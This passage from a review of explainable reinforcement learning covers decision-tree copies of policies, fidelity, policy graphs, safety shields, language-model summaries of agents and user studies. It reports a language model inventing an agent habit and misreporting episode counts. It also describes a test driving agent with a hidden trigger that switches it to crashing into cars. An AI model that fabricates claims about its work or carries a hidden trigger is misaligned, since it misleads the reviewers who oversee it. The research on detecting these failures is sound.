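where V(*s*) is the return expected if the network carries on from *s*. The weight is therefore the cost of taking the worst action there instead. If the network always takes its highest-valued action, this is the same as the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips.

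In each round, VIPER draws a new training set from the recorded states, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and trains an ordinary decision tree on it. Suppose a recording of the highway driver has 990 states on an empty road, each with a weight of 0.4, and ten behind a braking vehicle, each with a weight of 5.1. The ten states make up 1% of the recording but about 11% of the training set, so mistakes on them add more to the tree's training error than they would without the weights.

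Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with a proof about how much return a copy loses. The expected loss over a run is the sum of V(*s*) − Q(*s*, *a*) over the steps, where *s* is the state the copy has reached and *a* is the action it takes. A mismatch therefore matters only as much as the return it loses. They also prove a limit on the total loss, but only for a version of the algorithm with a convex loss function, which decision trees lack. VIPER is a heuristic based on that version.

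VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger. In the Atari game Pong, with the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as input, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. A 127-node VIPER tree scored 20. For cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a three-node tree with one question and two actions was enough. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* reports that trees can achieve better trade-offs between size and performance than VIPER's do.

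VIPER has the same blind spot as HIGHLIGHTS because its weights come from the network's own Q-values. In the pedestrian example, VIPER is 118 times as likely to sample the state behind the braking car for training as the state in front of the pedestrian. The resulting tree could easily brake for pedestrians even though the network drives on, so a reader would find a sensible rule that the agent doesn't follow.

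### What the tree's authors could prove

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because they are easier to verify than networks. Their most complete proof concerns a 31-node tree that plays a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Within each region of the state space, both the ball's motion and the tree's choice follow simple linear formulas, so a program called a solver can check that the paddle never misses the ball from any starting position in a defined range. The proof only requires showing that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, because the same argument then applies again.

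The tree had played perfectly in test games, but the solver found that it could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The paddle then moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues traced the problem to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and added a question at the top of the tree to select a safer one. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

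Their other proofs cover less. For cart-pole, they proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. For Atari Pong, they had no equations for the game and so couldn't prove that the tree wins. Instead they took five random states and calculated how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its action. This took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks directly, needed between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the same states on a network trained to play Pong, and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

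### A proof about the tree does not cover the network

Bastani and colleagues note that the tree failed at the losing position in simplified Pong but the original network did not, and that they had no way of knowing whether the network failed somewhere else.

The value of such a result therefore depends on which policy the developer deploys. If the developer deploys the network and uses the tree only to explain it, a reviewer who finds a fault in the tree has to run the network from the same position to check whether it has the same fault. A proof that the tree is safe doesn't show that the network is safe, because the network may act differently in some of the states that the proof covers. Ruling that out would require verifying the network too, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

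If the developer deploys the tree in place of the network, the fault is a real fault of the deployed agent, and the proof applies to that agent. Whether the proof holds in practice then depends only on how well the equations describe the environment. Deploying the tree can support the claim that serious failures are absent, at least under the conditions that the equations cover.

### How closely does the copy match?

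*Fidelity* measures how often a surrogate agrees with the agent on a stated set of states:

fidelity = (states in which both choose the same action) ÷ (all states in the set)

Average agreement over all visited states can hide the disagreements that matter most. Suppose an agent visits 10,000 states, of which 100 are dangerous, and a decision tree disagrees with the agent in 50 states, all of them dangerous. The tree agrees with the agent in 99.5% of all states but in only half of the dangerous ones.

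| States | Number | Same action | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100% |
| Dangerous | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,950 | 99.5% |

In a dangerous state, the tree predicts the agent's action no better than a random guess between two actions, although a reader who relies on the 99.5% figure will expect its predictions to be almost perfect.

If a fraction *p* of the states are dangerous and overall fidelity is *F*, fidelity in the dangerous states could be as low as 1 − (1 − *F*)/*p*, or zero if that number is negative. When 1% of states are dangerous, guaranteeing 95% fidelity in them requires overall fidelity of at least 99.95%. If only one state in a thousand is dangerous, a tree with 99.5% overall fidelity could disagree with the policy in all of them. Reviewers can measure fidelity separately in dangerous states, but they must first know which states those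 are and collect enough of them.

The result also depends on where the states come from. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out that a policy learned by imitation is based only on the states in its examples, so it may not work well in new ones. They add that even when fidelity is reasonable, the reader gets an explanation of the approximation, not of the original policy.

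High fidelity also does not mean that the copy performs well. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which the network walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a prize. A slightly smaller prize is at the right-hand end. A policy that always goes left earns nothing, even though it agrees with the network at every step except the turn. A policy that always goes right earns almost as much as the network, despite disagreeing with it until reaching the far end.

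### From recorded transitions to a graph

A tree gives only the action for one state, while a *policy graph* shows what tends to happen next. The graph's nodes are groups of similar states, and its arrows show how often the agent moves from one group to another.

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) builds such graphs from a log of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Its example is a small factory in which the agent has to make item 1. Item 1 requires items 3 and 4, and making item 3 uses up an item 4. Item 2 is useless. The agent can hold only one of each item, and it loses one point for every step that doesn't finish the job. The best plan is to make item 4, turn it into item 3, make another item 4 and combine the two.

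There are eight possible states before the job is finished, since the agent may or may not hold each of items 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the log contains all eight equally often. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It discards transitions in which the logged action is not the one the current policy would take.
2. It groups the remaining states by action. The agent makes item 4 in four of the states, item 3 in two and item 1 in two.
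3. Within each group, it scores each feature by how much the agent's expected return depends on it. The score is (average value without the feature − average value with it) × √(share without × share with). In the "make item 4" group, states without item 3 are worth −3 and states with it −1, so item 3 scores (−3 + 1) × √(0.5 × 0.5), or −1. Item 2 scores 0.
4. It finds the score furthest from zero and, if that exceeds a threshold, splits the group on that feature. With a threshold of 0.5, the "make item 4" group splits according to whether the agent holds item 3.
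5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no score exceeds the threshold.
6. It draws an arrow from one group to another for each observed move, labelled with the share of the first group's transitions that lead there.

The finished diagram is a chain of four nodes:

holds neither: make 4 → holds 4: make 3 → holds 3: make 4 → holds both: make 1 → finished

Every arrow has a probability of 1. A reader can see the plan, and can also see that the agent ignores item 2, because no group depends on it.

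In Topin and Veloso's tests, the factory grew from 32 states to over a billion, while the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. When outcomes in the factory were partly random, predictions became less accurate the further ahead they looked, partly because chaining the arrows assumes that the next group depends only on the current one. Topin and Veloso calculated the policies in these tests exactly instead of training neural networks, so the tests don't show how well the method works when a network's values are wrong. It would probably work badly in the pedestrian example. If the agent expects the same return whether or not a pedestrian is present, the pedestrian feature scores zero, and the state joins a group in which the agent keeps its speed on a clear road.

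People can also define the groups of states themselves. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) describe states with predicates that a person writes, and their method needs only observations of the agent. They warn that an explanation's reliability and readability tend to conflict. A graph with a few broad groups is easier to follow, but the agent may act differently in different states within the same group.

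Simplifying a graph can also hide the failures a safety reviewer is looking for. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) groups segments of robot runs by how the policy's network represents them, has an AI model caption each group, and links the groups to success or failure. The robots learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning. In a study, 16 of 18 participants preferred the graph to a video browser, although the two led to similarly good decisions about what training data to collect. By default, the tree-shaped version of the graph hides branches that fewer than 2% of runs follow. Participants analysed 60 runs per task, so a failure that happened once (1.7% of runs), by a route no other run took, would be hidden. Users can click on a node to watch the runs that passed through it, but they would need a reason to check that node.

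### Finite-state machines for agents with memory

Some policies use *recurrent* networks, which keep a memory of earlier observations. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert these into *finite-state machines*. They train small networks to compress the memory and the observations into codes whose digits are −1, 0 or 1, and insert these networks into the original policy. They then run the modified policy and record which memory code follows which. Each distinct code becomes a state of the machine, with an action attached, and a standard procedure merges states that are logically equivalent.

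For Pong, this reduced a perfect policy to three memory states and ten observations, and showed that the agent doesn't use its memory. The policy for Freeway, a game about crossing a road, presses "up" at every step, whatever is on the screen.

The machine for Breakout was less successful. After the player clears the first board, the game continues only if the player presses the fire button. The machine copied the agent's usual play well but didn't press the button, so its best version scored 423, while the original network scored 773. Koul and colleagues attribute the lower score to poor compression in rare parts of the game.

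Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the merging step also makes the machines hard to interpret, because it combines situations that look quite different to a person. They started from the unmerged machines and kept the points where the next state depends on the observation. They then removed these branches one at a time to test whether each affected the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every branch without lowering the score. One machine for Ms. Pac-Man had 43 branching points, and its score was still 3,060 after all of them were removed.

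A fixed sequence of actions did just as well, because these versions of the games involve no chance. A reader of the original diagram would have assumed that the agent was reacting to events in the game. The method worked less well for Lunar Lander, where starting conditions vary. After the simplification, one machine still had 184 branching points, too many to describe concisely.

### Deploying the readable policy itself

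If a copy can mislead people about the original, a developer could avoid the problem by deploying only a readable policy. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and the best-known advocate of this position, urges developers to use interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). The case is strong for a learned agent. A reviewer reads the same rules the agent follows, so fidelity is no longer a concern. Proofs apply to the deployed agent, and an engineer can repair a fault by editing a rule, as Bastani and colleagues did in simplified Pong.

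Developers can get a readable policy by distilling a network into one or by training one directly. Saulières lists 54 works that use direct training. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree extracted from a network performs poorly if a tree can't approximate that network well. Direct training avoids this problem. CUSTARD, a direct method that Milani and colleagues describe, adds tree-building actions to the agent's ordinary actions, so the agent learns the tree's tests and the policy together.

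A policy rewritten as rules may perform worse than the original or be too large to read. The table gives results from Bastani and colleagues for decision trees and from Koul and colleagues for finite-state machines. For each game, it shows only the finite-state machine that scored best.

| Task | Readable policy | Network's score | Readable policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | tree, 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
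| Atari Pong | tree, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running robot) | tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| Breakout | machine, 8 states | 773 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | machine, 6 states | 1,820 | 1,430 |

The half-cheetah tree loses only 4% of the reward, but it has 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read and keep in mind. A solver might still be able to check a tree of that size, so a policy can be verifiable without being readable. The two machines are small, but a neural network turns each screen image into the code the machine responds to, so only part of the policy is readable.

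These measurements date from 2018 and come from games and simulated robots, so they give little evidence of how much performance a readable policy would lose in a task like city driving. Average scores also don't show what kind of performance is lost. A 4% drop could mean that the robot runs slightly slower all the time, or that it falls at the start of one run in 25.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods for finding decision trees that represent optimal policies often fail to scale to large environments. Their own approach keeps the neural network and makes a different part of the system readable.

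### Explaining a safety shield with small trees

Their method starts from a *shield*, a component that blocks unsafe actions and lets the agent choose freely among the rest. To build one, engineers need a model of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome, and a safety rule such as "never collide". A program then calculates the risk of each action in each state, which is the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the user. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the safest action.

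A shield is normally a huge table of states and permitted actions, which is about as hard to understand as a network. Rieder and colleagues explain it in three stages. Suppose a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and a person asks why the car may not keep its speed:

- A decision tree for the whole shield sorts states by risk. It places this one among the states in which some actions are too risky, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
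- A second tree, which covers only that group of states, shows that braking is the only permitted action when the distance is below 5 metres.
- A diagram of possible outcomes shows that keeping speed would bring the car to position 5, from which it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

For a simulated three-lane highway where the car can change speed, the shield's table has 232,216 entries. A single tree representing the whole table has 555 nodes. Splitting the explanation into two stages gives a first tree of 57 nodes and second-stage trees averaging 45 nodes.

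Both kinds of tree match the shield in every state of the model, so their fidelity is 100%. The shield calculates risks from the model rather than from the agent's Q-values, so an agent that misjudges pedestrians would still have to brake for them if the model includes pedestrians and predicts their movements correctly. If the model leaves them out, the car may hit someone even though the trees describe the shield perfectly.

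The meaning of the guarantee also depends on the threshold. In the highway tests the threshold was zero, which rules out collisions within the model as long as the car starts from a state where it can still avoid one. In a test on a slippery grid with holes, the threshold was 7.5%. That limit applies to each decision separately and assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that keeps taking permitted risks could fall into a hole in more than 7.5% of runs.

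Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes in a tree. They leave a user study to future work, so it is unknown whether a reviewer reading a 57-node tree would notice that it has no rule for pedestrians.

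## Can a language model write the summary?

A page of prose is easier to take in than a set of clips or a decision tree, and researchers have begun using language models to write such summaries from recordings of the agent.

The method with the fullest evaluation is SySLLM, short for "Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models". Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir first described it in *SySLLM* (2025). A larger team presented the latest version of the work, *From Actions to Words*, at a conference in May 2026.

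### From a log to a page of text

Most of the tests used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent has tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door. The method has six steps:

1. The agent plays 50 episodes, or complete runs.
2. At each step, a program called a captioner turns what the agent observes into words, such as the position of a key. Another captioner does the same for the action, for example "move forward".
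3. The program stores both captions in a log, with the episode number, the step number and the reward so far.
4. The log goes into a prompt that explains the task and asks for a summary. The prompt requests recurring patterns, differences between episodes, figures such as the number of steps, and an estimate of how far the agent can see.
5. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo, writes ten candidate summaries.
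6. A second model converts each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program averages the ten lists, ranks the candidates by their distance from this average and selects the fifth closest.

Admoni and colleagues chose the middle of the ranking as a compromise, because candidates near the average tend to make general statements, while those further away include more details of particular situations. But the distances measure only how much the candidates resemble one another, so the ranking can't expose a mistake that all ten contain. A candidate that is alone in mentioning a strange event in a single episode may also be far from the average and not be chosen.

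When a log is too long for the language model, the program splits it and has the model summarise each part, then summarise those summaries. The researchers needed this for Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, where they logged only five episodes per agent. An unusual event then reaches the final summary only if the model keeps it in both rounds. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on how much text a model can take in may hide rare behaviours.

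SySLLM doesn't use Q-values, so the driving agent's mistaken estimates wouldn't keep the pedestrian out of the summary, as they would with HIGHLIGHTS. However, the language model's only input is the captions. MiniGrid's captioner uses hand-written rules for objects such as keys and doors. If a captioner for driving had no rule for pedestrians, its captions of the collision would leave the pedestrian out.

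### What the experts agreed with

The researchers summarised nine agents. Three had to unlock a door: one with a wide view, one that saw only a 3 × 3 area and one that acted at random. Four others each had one task: avoiding moving obstacles, getting past lava, opening two doors in the right order or finding a way through walls. The last two played Crafter, one of them at random.

Six graduate students who had trained such agents served as experts, three for each agent. Each watched a video of about two minutes and wrote a summary, following almost the same instructions as the language model. The researchers broke all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving one point for a match and half a point for a partial match.

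*Recall* is the share of an expert's claims that SySLLM's summary also contains. If an expert made five claims and the summary matched three fully and one partly, recall is 3.5 ÷ 5, or 0.7. The researchers then showed each expert the SySLLM claims that the expert had not made and asked whether they were right. *Precision* is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts had either made or accepted.

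Across eight agents, mean recall was 0.840 (range 0.687 to 0.931) and mean precision was 0.839 (range 0.769 to 0.929). The random door-opening agent is excluded because it has no scores. Both versions of the work report the same means.

The precision of 0.839 reflects how well the claims fitted the two minutes of video the experts watched. The experts couldn't tell whether a claim held in other episodes or in situations that never came up, so the share of claims that are true of the agent could differ from 84%. They might have accepted a false claim because the video contained no exceptions, or rejected a true one because the video never showed the behaviour. They also gave identical ratings only 70% of the time. Recall has a similar weakness, because omitting a fault that neither the experts nor the language model noticed doesn't lower either score.

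All the experts rejected one claim about the agent that had to get through walls: "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." MiniGrid agents receive their view automatically at each step and have no action for checking a tile, so the language model probably made up this habit.

The one summary that Admoni and colleagues print in full, for the door-opening agent with the wide view, has other errors. It refers to 70 episodes, but the log contained 50. (The 70 may come from the prompt, which gives it as the maximum number of steps in an episode.) The summary also reports no evidence that the agent ever got stuck. But this type of agent opened the door in only 93% of 500 test episodes. At that rate, a 50-episode log would contain three or four failures on average, and the chance of it containing none is under 3%. The summary never mentions a failed episode, though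 it does give an average number of steps "when successful". The experts' precision score for this agent was 0.864, above the mean.

GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but no model can report an event that is missing from the log.

### Readers preferred text but identified agents no better

The researchers also recruited 200 people online and analysed answers from 192 of them. Each participant watched two minutes of an agent trying to unlock a door, then rated a written SySLLM summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of the same agent. The written summary scored higher on all eight scales, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

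Participants then received a summary, as either text or clips, and had to pick the agent it described from three 20-second videos. They did this once for each of the three door-opening agents. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ statistically significantly for any agent. For the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. In a deployment review, such confidence could lead someone to approve an agent too readily.

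The task was also fairly easy, since the three agents behaved very differently. A reviewer usually has to spot a fault in a competent agent, which this study didn't test.

Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons. One had noticed the agent turning corners at random and remarked, "The summary explains why." But the log contains only observations, actions and rewards, so any reason in the summary is the language model's guess. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026), a paper on Admoni's doctoral research, warns that as explanations become more abstract and fluent, it gets harder to assess whether they reflect what the agent really does.

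### What can "consistently avoids lava" rest on?

SySLLM's summary of the agent that has to get past lava includes the sentence "The agent consistently avoids lava, demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards." The first half is a claim about the agent's typical behaviour, and there is good evidence for it. The agent's success rate over 500 test episodes rounds to 1.00, so it probably completed all or nearly all of the 50 logged episodes without touching lava.

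A safety reviewer might take "consistently" to mean that the agent can be trusted near lava, and 50 episodes can't establish that. If the agent walks into lava in an average of one episode per 100, there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that a log of 50 episodes contains no such accident, and that log would support the same sentence from the language model. The 500 test episodes are stronger evidence, but they come from an ordinary performance test, which a reviewer could consult without any summary.

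"Consistently" also leaves out how often the agent could have failed. A program could search the log for every step at which lava was directly ahead and count how often the agent moved forward. If there were 80 such steps and the agent turned away each time, the summary could read: "In 50 episodes, the agent faced lava 80 times and never stepped into it." This version is less fluent, but a reader can check it and see how much experience supports it.

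The log does not show the awareness of hazards that the second half of the sentence describes. An agent that had only learned to head for the goal through the gap in the lava could produce the same log. To tell the two possibilities apart, someone would have to run the agent in a layout where the direct route to the goal crosses lava.

Comparing a claim with a success rate may not test it either. *From Actions to Words* pairs several claims with performance figures that are supposed to support them. For example, it pairs the claim that the same agent consistently jumps the gap with the success rate of 1.00, but MiniGrid has no jump action. The success rate measures how often the agent reached the goal, not how it got there.

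### "Must" and "may" in summaries of a team

Text about several agents has to convey who does what, who works together and in what order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* does this without a language model. Each robot acts on its own observations, and there is no shared clock. The algorithm merges the robots' sequences of completed tasks from one episode into a diagram, in which an arrow from task A to task C means that A was completed before C.

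Suppose robot 1 completes task A and then joins robot 2 for task C, while robot 3 completes task B alone. Robot 1's record shows that A came before C, but no record shows whether B came before or after C. If the pattern holds in the other episodes, a template produces text stating that A must be completed before robots 1 and 2 can do C, and that B may also need to be completed first. This wording is more careful than "consistently" because it distinguishes an order that the records show from one that they don't. But "must" is based on the simulated episodes, and the robots might do C without A in an episode that nobody has run.

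The paper proves that each diagram is correct and complete for a single episode, meaning that it contradicts no robot's task sequence and omits none. In a search-and-rescue simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so a reviewer who saw one diagram would know what happened in only 1% of the runs. Carefully worded explanations can also be of little use to the reader. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the explanations of when robots complete a task contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

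In one study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with these team summaries, shown as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules, and 3.1 with separate graphs for each robot. Another 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better from the "must" and "may" explanations than from explanations that listed only certain conditions.

### Testing the text against the agent

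Experts' agreement is an indirect test of a summary. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) test text more directly by turning it back into rules. To produce the text, they record 10,000 time steps of an agent's behaviour, convert measurements into levels such as "low" and "high", and group the situations in which the agent took each action. A template then turns the most common situations into sentences. One of their agents adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas, and the text lists the levels of interference and signal quality at which the agent tilts them up.

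A program then converts the sentences into rules and measures how often the rules match the recorded actions. The best average across four environments was about 80%, so a reader who took the text literally would be wrong on about one action in five. The error rate could be higher in new situations, because Terra and colleagues used the same recordings to write the text and to score it.

Leaving out uncommon situations raised agreement from 63%, when the text covered every recorded situation, to 67%, when it covered only the most common 70% of each group. Terra and colleagues conclude that the uncommon situations are mostly outliers, but those situations may include the dangerous ones.

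Terra and colleagues also let the rules control the antennas. One set of rules earned 98% of the original agent's reward but chose the same action as the agent only 70% of the time. Another set chose the same action 80% of the time but earned 91% of the reward. As in Bastani and colleagues' corridor, a copy can score well without matching the agent.

They also tried three language models for writing the text, but the models left out information and misreported some observations. In the final system, a language model only translates the user's question into a database query. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses language models to choose and run existing explanation tools in response to a user's questions.

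In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) test whether language models understand an agent's environment well enough to explain decisions in it. They use a *model checker*, a program that works through every state of a formal model and calculates exact probabilities, such as the chance of reaching the goal from a given state. The language models answer questions about seven small environments, including a slippery grid with holes, and a program marks their answers against the model checker's results.

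The strongest of three openly available models scored 85% on questions chosen to be difficult, the next scored 70% and the smallest scored 43%. Random answers scored 51%. The hardest questions included which action is the worst in a given state, and whether a set of states includes a dead end, from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. A language model that gets these wrong could describe an agent's usual route accurately and still fail to recognise a dangerous move in the log.

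These questions concern the best behaviour in each environment, not what a particular agent does, so a language model could answer them correctly and still misdescribe the agent. Gross and Spieker point out that a model checker can analyse a fixed policy in the same way. With a formal model of the lava world, it could calculate the exact probability that the agent ever steps into lava, and a reviewer could replace "consistently" in the summary with that number.

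## Do people judge agents better after seeing a summary?

Researchers have tested clip-based summaries on people since 2018. In a typical experiment, paid participants watch clips of agents playing a simple game or driving on a simulated highway, then answer questions with known answers. Well-chosen clips have usually helped people pick the better of two agents. They have helped less with predicting what an agent will do next, and few studies have asked people when they would take control from the agent.

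### Picking the better of two agents

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The weakest had trained for 200 games and scored 2,262 points on average, the middle one had trained for 400 and scored 2,732, and the strongest had trained for 2,000 and scored 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play for them. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

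In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of the agent's play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the opening clips. (If people chose correctly half the time with random clips, they would do so about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.) The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the middle agent with the strongest. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the difference between the weakest and the strongest was obvious even from random clips.

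The opening clips were most misleading for that last pair, which should have been the easiest. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent took more risks early in the game, and that viewers mistook this for poor play. A reviewer who simply watches an agent until time runs out could be misled in the same way, even though the footage is genuine.

In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weaker agents were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often based this choice on a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent. They were right, but good players get caught too, so the same reasoning could have led them to the wrong agent if they had seen different clips.

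In the first of two experiments by Amitai and Amir, 74 people compared pairs of agents playing Frogger. The three agents were all competent, with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent often failed to identify the better one, even when it scored twice as much as the other. Their comments suggest that they marked down the best agent because of one clip, in which the frog hopped between logs and looked indecisive. People who saw clips of the agents disagreeing did significantly better on all three pairs.

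*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) extended the Pac-Man results to agents based on deep neural networks. Its 133 participants compared three agents that had learned from different rewards. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose the better agent 70% of the time. Those who saw random clips did so 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

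Two other groups saw the same clips with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice. They were right 71% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and 65% with random ones, and neither figure was significantly higher than without the maps. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over the whole screen, when it had not yet learned what mattered.

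Developers often need to compare an agent with an updated version of itself. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct an agent's moves in a small grid world with coloured balls and lava. After each of five rounds, a program picked the policy that best agreed with the corrections from a ready-made set, and participants decided whether to adopt it. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse. They analysed the answers of 280 people.

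One group of participants watched the old and new policies on the board where the participants had made their corrections. A second group watched them on the board where the policies' scores differed most. When the new policy's average score across 18 boards was no better than the old one's, the first group rejected it 42.0% of the time and the second group 72.7%. In a control group that saw no demonstration, 35% of updates failed to raise the average score. At that rate, for every 100 updates offered, the first group would adopt about 20 unhelpful ones and the second group about 10.

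The program had to calculate both policies' scores with the true reward function to find the most revealing board. A developer who trusts that function could compare the average scores directly, without a viewer. A viewer is needed when the reward function leaves out something that matters, but participants in this study judged the agents by the same rewards that the program used.

### Working out an agent's priorities

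Huber and colleagues also asked participants what each agent was trying to do. Participants had to select the objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy, such as power pills for an agent that earned a reward only for eating them. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips scored 2.5 on average across the three agents, and those who saw random clips scored 1.5. Among participants whose clips included saliency maps, the averages were 2.55 and 0.73. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips led to significantly higher scores than random clips both with and without maps, but the maps brought no significant gain. The maps may have helped people describe the strategies in their own words. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score for these descriptions was 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.088).

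*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested a more direct way of showing an agent's priorities. In *reward decomposition*, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part of its reward, and a bar chart shows how much each part contributes to the total. A driving agent's chart might show that most of its expected future reward comes from speed and little from keeping right. Participants said which of two goals the agent valued more, or whether it valued them equally.

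After screening, 127 people remained in the highway experiment and 159 in the Pac-Man one. The bar charts significantly improved accuracy in both. HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips only in Pac-Man. The groups with bar charts saw still images while the others watched videos, so the difference in format could also have affected the results.

Clips alone did especially badly when an agent's priorities were close. One highway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Only 26% of people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18% of those who watched random clips recognised that it preferred speed, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS states with bar charts, 55% recognised the preference.

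Bar charts could also expose wrong estimates like those in the pedestrian example. A chart for that state would show that the agent's estimated penalty for keeping its speed is almost zero, and a viewer who could see the pedestrian would immediately recognise the mistake. But HIGHLIGHTS would leave that state out of the summary, so the viewer would not see it.

In a second experiment, Amitai and Amir asked 45 people which of two highway agents had more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. Clips of disagreements led to significantly better answers than HIGHLIGHTS clips for one pair of agents but not for the other. HIGHLIGHTS did badly on the first pair because its clips of a distance-keeping agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which the other agent preferred. For the second pair, some disagreement clips showed another distance-keeping agent driving fast in an empty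 lane, which made it look less careful than it was. A few clips can misrepresent an agent's habits by chance, whichever method selects them.

### Predicting the next action

Lage and colleagues gave 147 people a summary of an agent's behaviour and asked them to predict its action in nine situations that weren't in the summary. Some participants saw an agent prescribing HIV drugs, with the names of the disease and medicines disguised. Others saw an agent moving across a grid of coloured tiles. In each group, half saw a summary designed for a reader who imitates the agent, and half saw one designed for a reader who infers its goals.

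| Task | Imitator's summary | Goal-inferring reader's summary | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

Only the difference in the HIV task was significant. In that task, 78% of participants said they had looked for similar cases, which is what the imitator's summary assumes. On the grid, people's methods varied more. Those who described working out the agent's goal correctly predicted 66% of its actions, compared with 27% for those who described copying similar cases.

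These results are the most discouraging for predicting an agent's behaviour from a summary. Participants in both tasks were wrong more than half the time on average, whichever summary they saw, even though the problems were small and the summary was still in view. Simulated readers that matched their summaries predicted between 67% and 100% of the same actions, so the summaries contained much of the necessary information, but people often failed to extract it. For instance, some grid participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by tile colour.

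Lage and colleagues chose test situations that covered the possible actions equally, so nobody could score well by always giving the most common answer. The scores are therefore a fair measure of what people learned, but they don't separately measure accuracy in situations where a wrong prediction would be dangerous.

### Searching for a fault

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested whether people could use a system called ASQ-IT to query recordings of an agent. In the first experiment, 40 people without training in logic spent about ten minutes learning the system. They then matched queries to videos and written descriptions, with four options per question. About 90% chose correctly on four of the six questions.

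Two misunderstandings accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers. Some people confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the condition that had to hold in the middle of a clip. Mistakes like these could hide a problem in a safety review. For example, a reviewer who wants to know how the agent behaves behind a slow car, but searches for clips with a car behind the agent, would see ordinary driving and might conclude that there was no problem.

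In the second experiment, 13 graduate students had to find out what triggered a change in a driving agent's behaviour. The researchers had built the agent from two policies. The first drove normally until a trigger event, such as the agent being in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and then the second took over. In one version the second policy always headed for the top lane, and in another it tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five browsed 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. With groups this small, only a very large difference between the two methods could be statistically significant.

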